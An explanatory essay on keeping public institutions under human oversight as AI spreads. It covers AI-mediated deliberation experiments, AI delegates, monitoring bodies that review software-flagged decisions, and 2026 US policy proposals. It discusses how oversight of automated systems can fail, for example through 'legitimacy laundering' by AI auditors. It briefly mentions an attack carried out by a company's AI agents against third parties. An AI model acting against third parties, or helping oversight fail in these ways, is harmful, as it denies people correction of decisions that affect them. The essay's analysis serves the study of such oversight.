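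Rahwan and colleagues built an online survey of moral dilemmas to find out what people expect of driverless cars, and by 2017 it had collected more than 30 million decisions. A survey can show where people disagree, but it doesn't produce an agreement, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Rahwan also points out that technology changes what people find acceptable, as smartphones did with privacy. A system could therefore come to meet public expectations partly by changing them.

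Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected people to hear evidence and negotiate. An assembly can help people agree on an aim, but someone else usually has the power to act on it. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove it. In British Columbia, an assembly spent most of 2004 designing a new voting system. About 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the government had required 60%, so the system was not adopted.

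Assemblies are also small and slow, and AI might help with both. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, reports experiments with the "Habermas Machine", a language model that mediates between people who disagree. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner through a simulated vote. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

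Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so a skilled facilitator might have done better. The machine did not check facts, and group members did not exchange arguments directly. A statement that everyone likes may also avoid the hard choice.

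People may not want such a mediator, either. In a later survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that telling people AI would run a deliberation made them less willing to join and led them to expect worse discussions. If people who distrust AI stay away, the group reaches agreement partly because they are missing.

Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI delegates, each of which would argue for one person's interests and keep up with negotiations that move too fast for people. They don't test the idea. The nearest evidence comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2024 built simulations of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. If a participant repeated 80% of her answers, her simulation would match 68%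 of her original answers.

That accuracy applies to familiar survey questions, but a delegate would have to bargain over new ones. De Marzo and colleagues also found that AI agents tend to follow the majority, so a thousand delegates could drift towards a position that few of their owners hold. A company that supplied delegates to millions of voters could shift the positions of all those delegates with one update. Even if a delegate represents its owner's views accurately, she gets less practice at making political judgements, and she needs that practice to notice when the delegate stops representing her accurately.

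### Software that flags and people who judge

Engin and colleagues want new public bodies to watch automated decisions continuously. Existing oversight works at intervals, through elections, hearings and annual reports, so a parliament that examines a system once a session sees only past decisions. In the "hybrid institutions" they propose, software would monitor decisions as fast as other software makes them and pick out those that need human judgement. People would then judge those decisions and have the authority to correct the system.

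These bodies would look for combined effects as well as single errors. Removing one post from a social network rarely matters much, but a pattern across millions of removals can limit what the public is able to discuss. Although people could not make each of those decisions themselves, Engin and colleagues argue that the state must still have an institution that can detect and correct the pattern. They count this duty as part of the non-delegable core.

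Proponents of these proposals acknowledge that no jurisdiction has arrangements that fully keep institutions under human direction. Most of their evidence shows that such arrangements are lacking. For example, a study of how British universities used generative AI in the national assessment of research found that each university adopted it in its own way and that no body could oversee the overall pattern.

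The people in a hybrid institution see mainly what the software shows them, so someone has to check the software that flags issues for them. Engin and colleagues reject using a second program for this because a chain of programs reviewing one another never reaches a person who can bear responsibility. Sahoo warns that it could even make matters worse through what he calls "legitimacy laundering". If AI auditors handle people's objections and almost never uphold them, a public register of objections makes the system look accountable while nothing changes.

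When software flags possibly harmful decisions for review, people can check for harm it missed by also examining cases it did not flag. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, of which 10,000 are harmful. The software flags 20,000 cases, including 6,000 of the harmful ones. The review looks productive because nearly a third of the files contain a harmful decision, but reviewers never see the other 4,000. If they also examine 2,000 unflagged cases chosen at random, they should find about eight harmful ones. Since the sample covers about one in 490 unflagged cases, this is enough to show that the software misses thousands, though not exactly how many. An agency that retrained its software only on flagged cases would repeat the mistake of police who look for crime only where they have already recorded it.

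A random sample of files cannot reveal harm that is not visible in any individual file, such as a 2% rise in rents. To detect such harm, the institution needs figures for whole groups and a record of earlier conditions. It also needs authority over the right organisations, which can be hard to arrange even for one public service. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls the data protection and medical device rules that apply to AI used in them.

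### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

American policy in late 2026 focuses on the companies that build the most powerful models. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic followed in December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). By the end of that month, each company is to form a safety team, announce a timetable for technical controls and hire an external auditor, who has no deadline for finishing the work. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

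Congress also has three larger bills before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Measure | Who would examine the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company teams and auditors hired by the companies | Voluntary |
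| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The Accord deals with each company's own controls. Six companies could all pass their audits while the systems they sell to landlords, employers and agencies together change how those institutions work.

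The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the combined effect of many systems. Its regulator could require every frontier developer to keep to limits on capability growth and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Because these rules would bind every developer, they could ease the competition Critch describes. The emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues object that most of the other measures would take 18 months. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability suits a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents, where one company ran all the agents, better than it suits harm that accumulates from the ordinary use of many systems.

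None of this would have applied to most of the older cases. Robodebt averaged incomes with arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand, and rent-setting software did not need a frontier model. In both cases, the harm came from the organisations using the software. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that a draft circulated in June left most such users outside its direct scope.

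State laws can fill part of the gap, as those on rents in New York and pricing in California are meant to do. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a federal draft from June that would have overridden state rules for three years. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

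### The case for restraint

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president defended this position when the Accord was signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, less kindly described the Accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". There are good reasons to be wary of stronger central direction, whatever one thinks of the Accord.

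Hayek's objection to planners also applies to regulators, because a national office cannot know which decisions in thousands of workplaces need a person. A single rule may force a hospital to review trivial alerts while missing the one its nurses worry about. Restraint and bans both have drawbacks, and Engin and colleagues say that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would clearly serve people better. Local rules can draw on local knowledge, and differences between states let people compare results. Supporters of a national standard answer that companies would face a patchwork of state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this was one of the arguments for the FRONTIER Act when its sponsors introduced it in July.

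Regulation can also protect the large companies it is supposed to restrain, because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. A $5 million audit would use 0.05% of a developer's revenue if it brings in $10 billion, but 25% if it brings in $20 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by scaling duties to a developer's size.

Large companies may also gain from weak rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, served the company's business interests and could prevent stronger rules later. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson who was asked about the draft stressed that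 it requires developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

The hardest objection to answer is that an office with the power to stop any model, or to decide how much human oversight each company needs, would be worth capturing. Engin and colleagues warn that a state which takes control of platforms but uses opaque systems on its own citizens has only centralised the problem. Courts, separate regulators and protected state laws make capture harder, but they also slow decisions somewhat.

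These objections apply most to measures that are hard to withdraw, such as a licensing system that a whole industry has organised itself around. A government can drop other measures if they prove useless, such as a public record of where agencies use software or having a few officials decide cases by hand, so the objections apply much less to them. Congress could also put an expiry date on the regulator's powers, though it would have to be more willing to let them lapse than it was with the Patriot Act.
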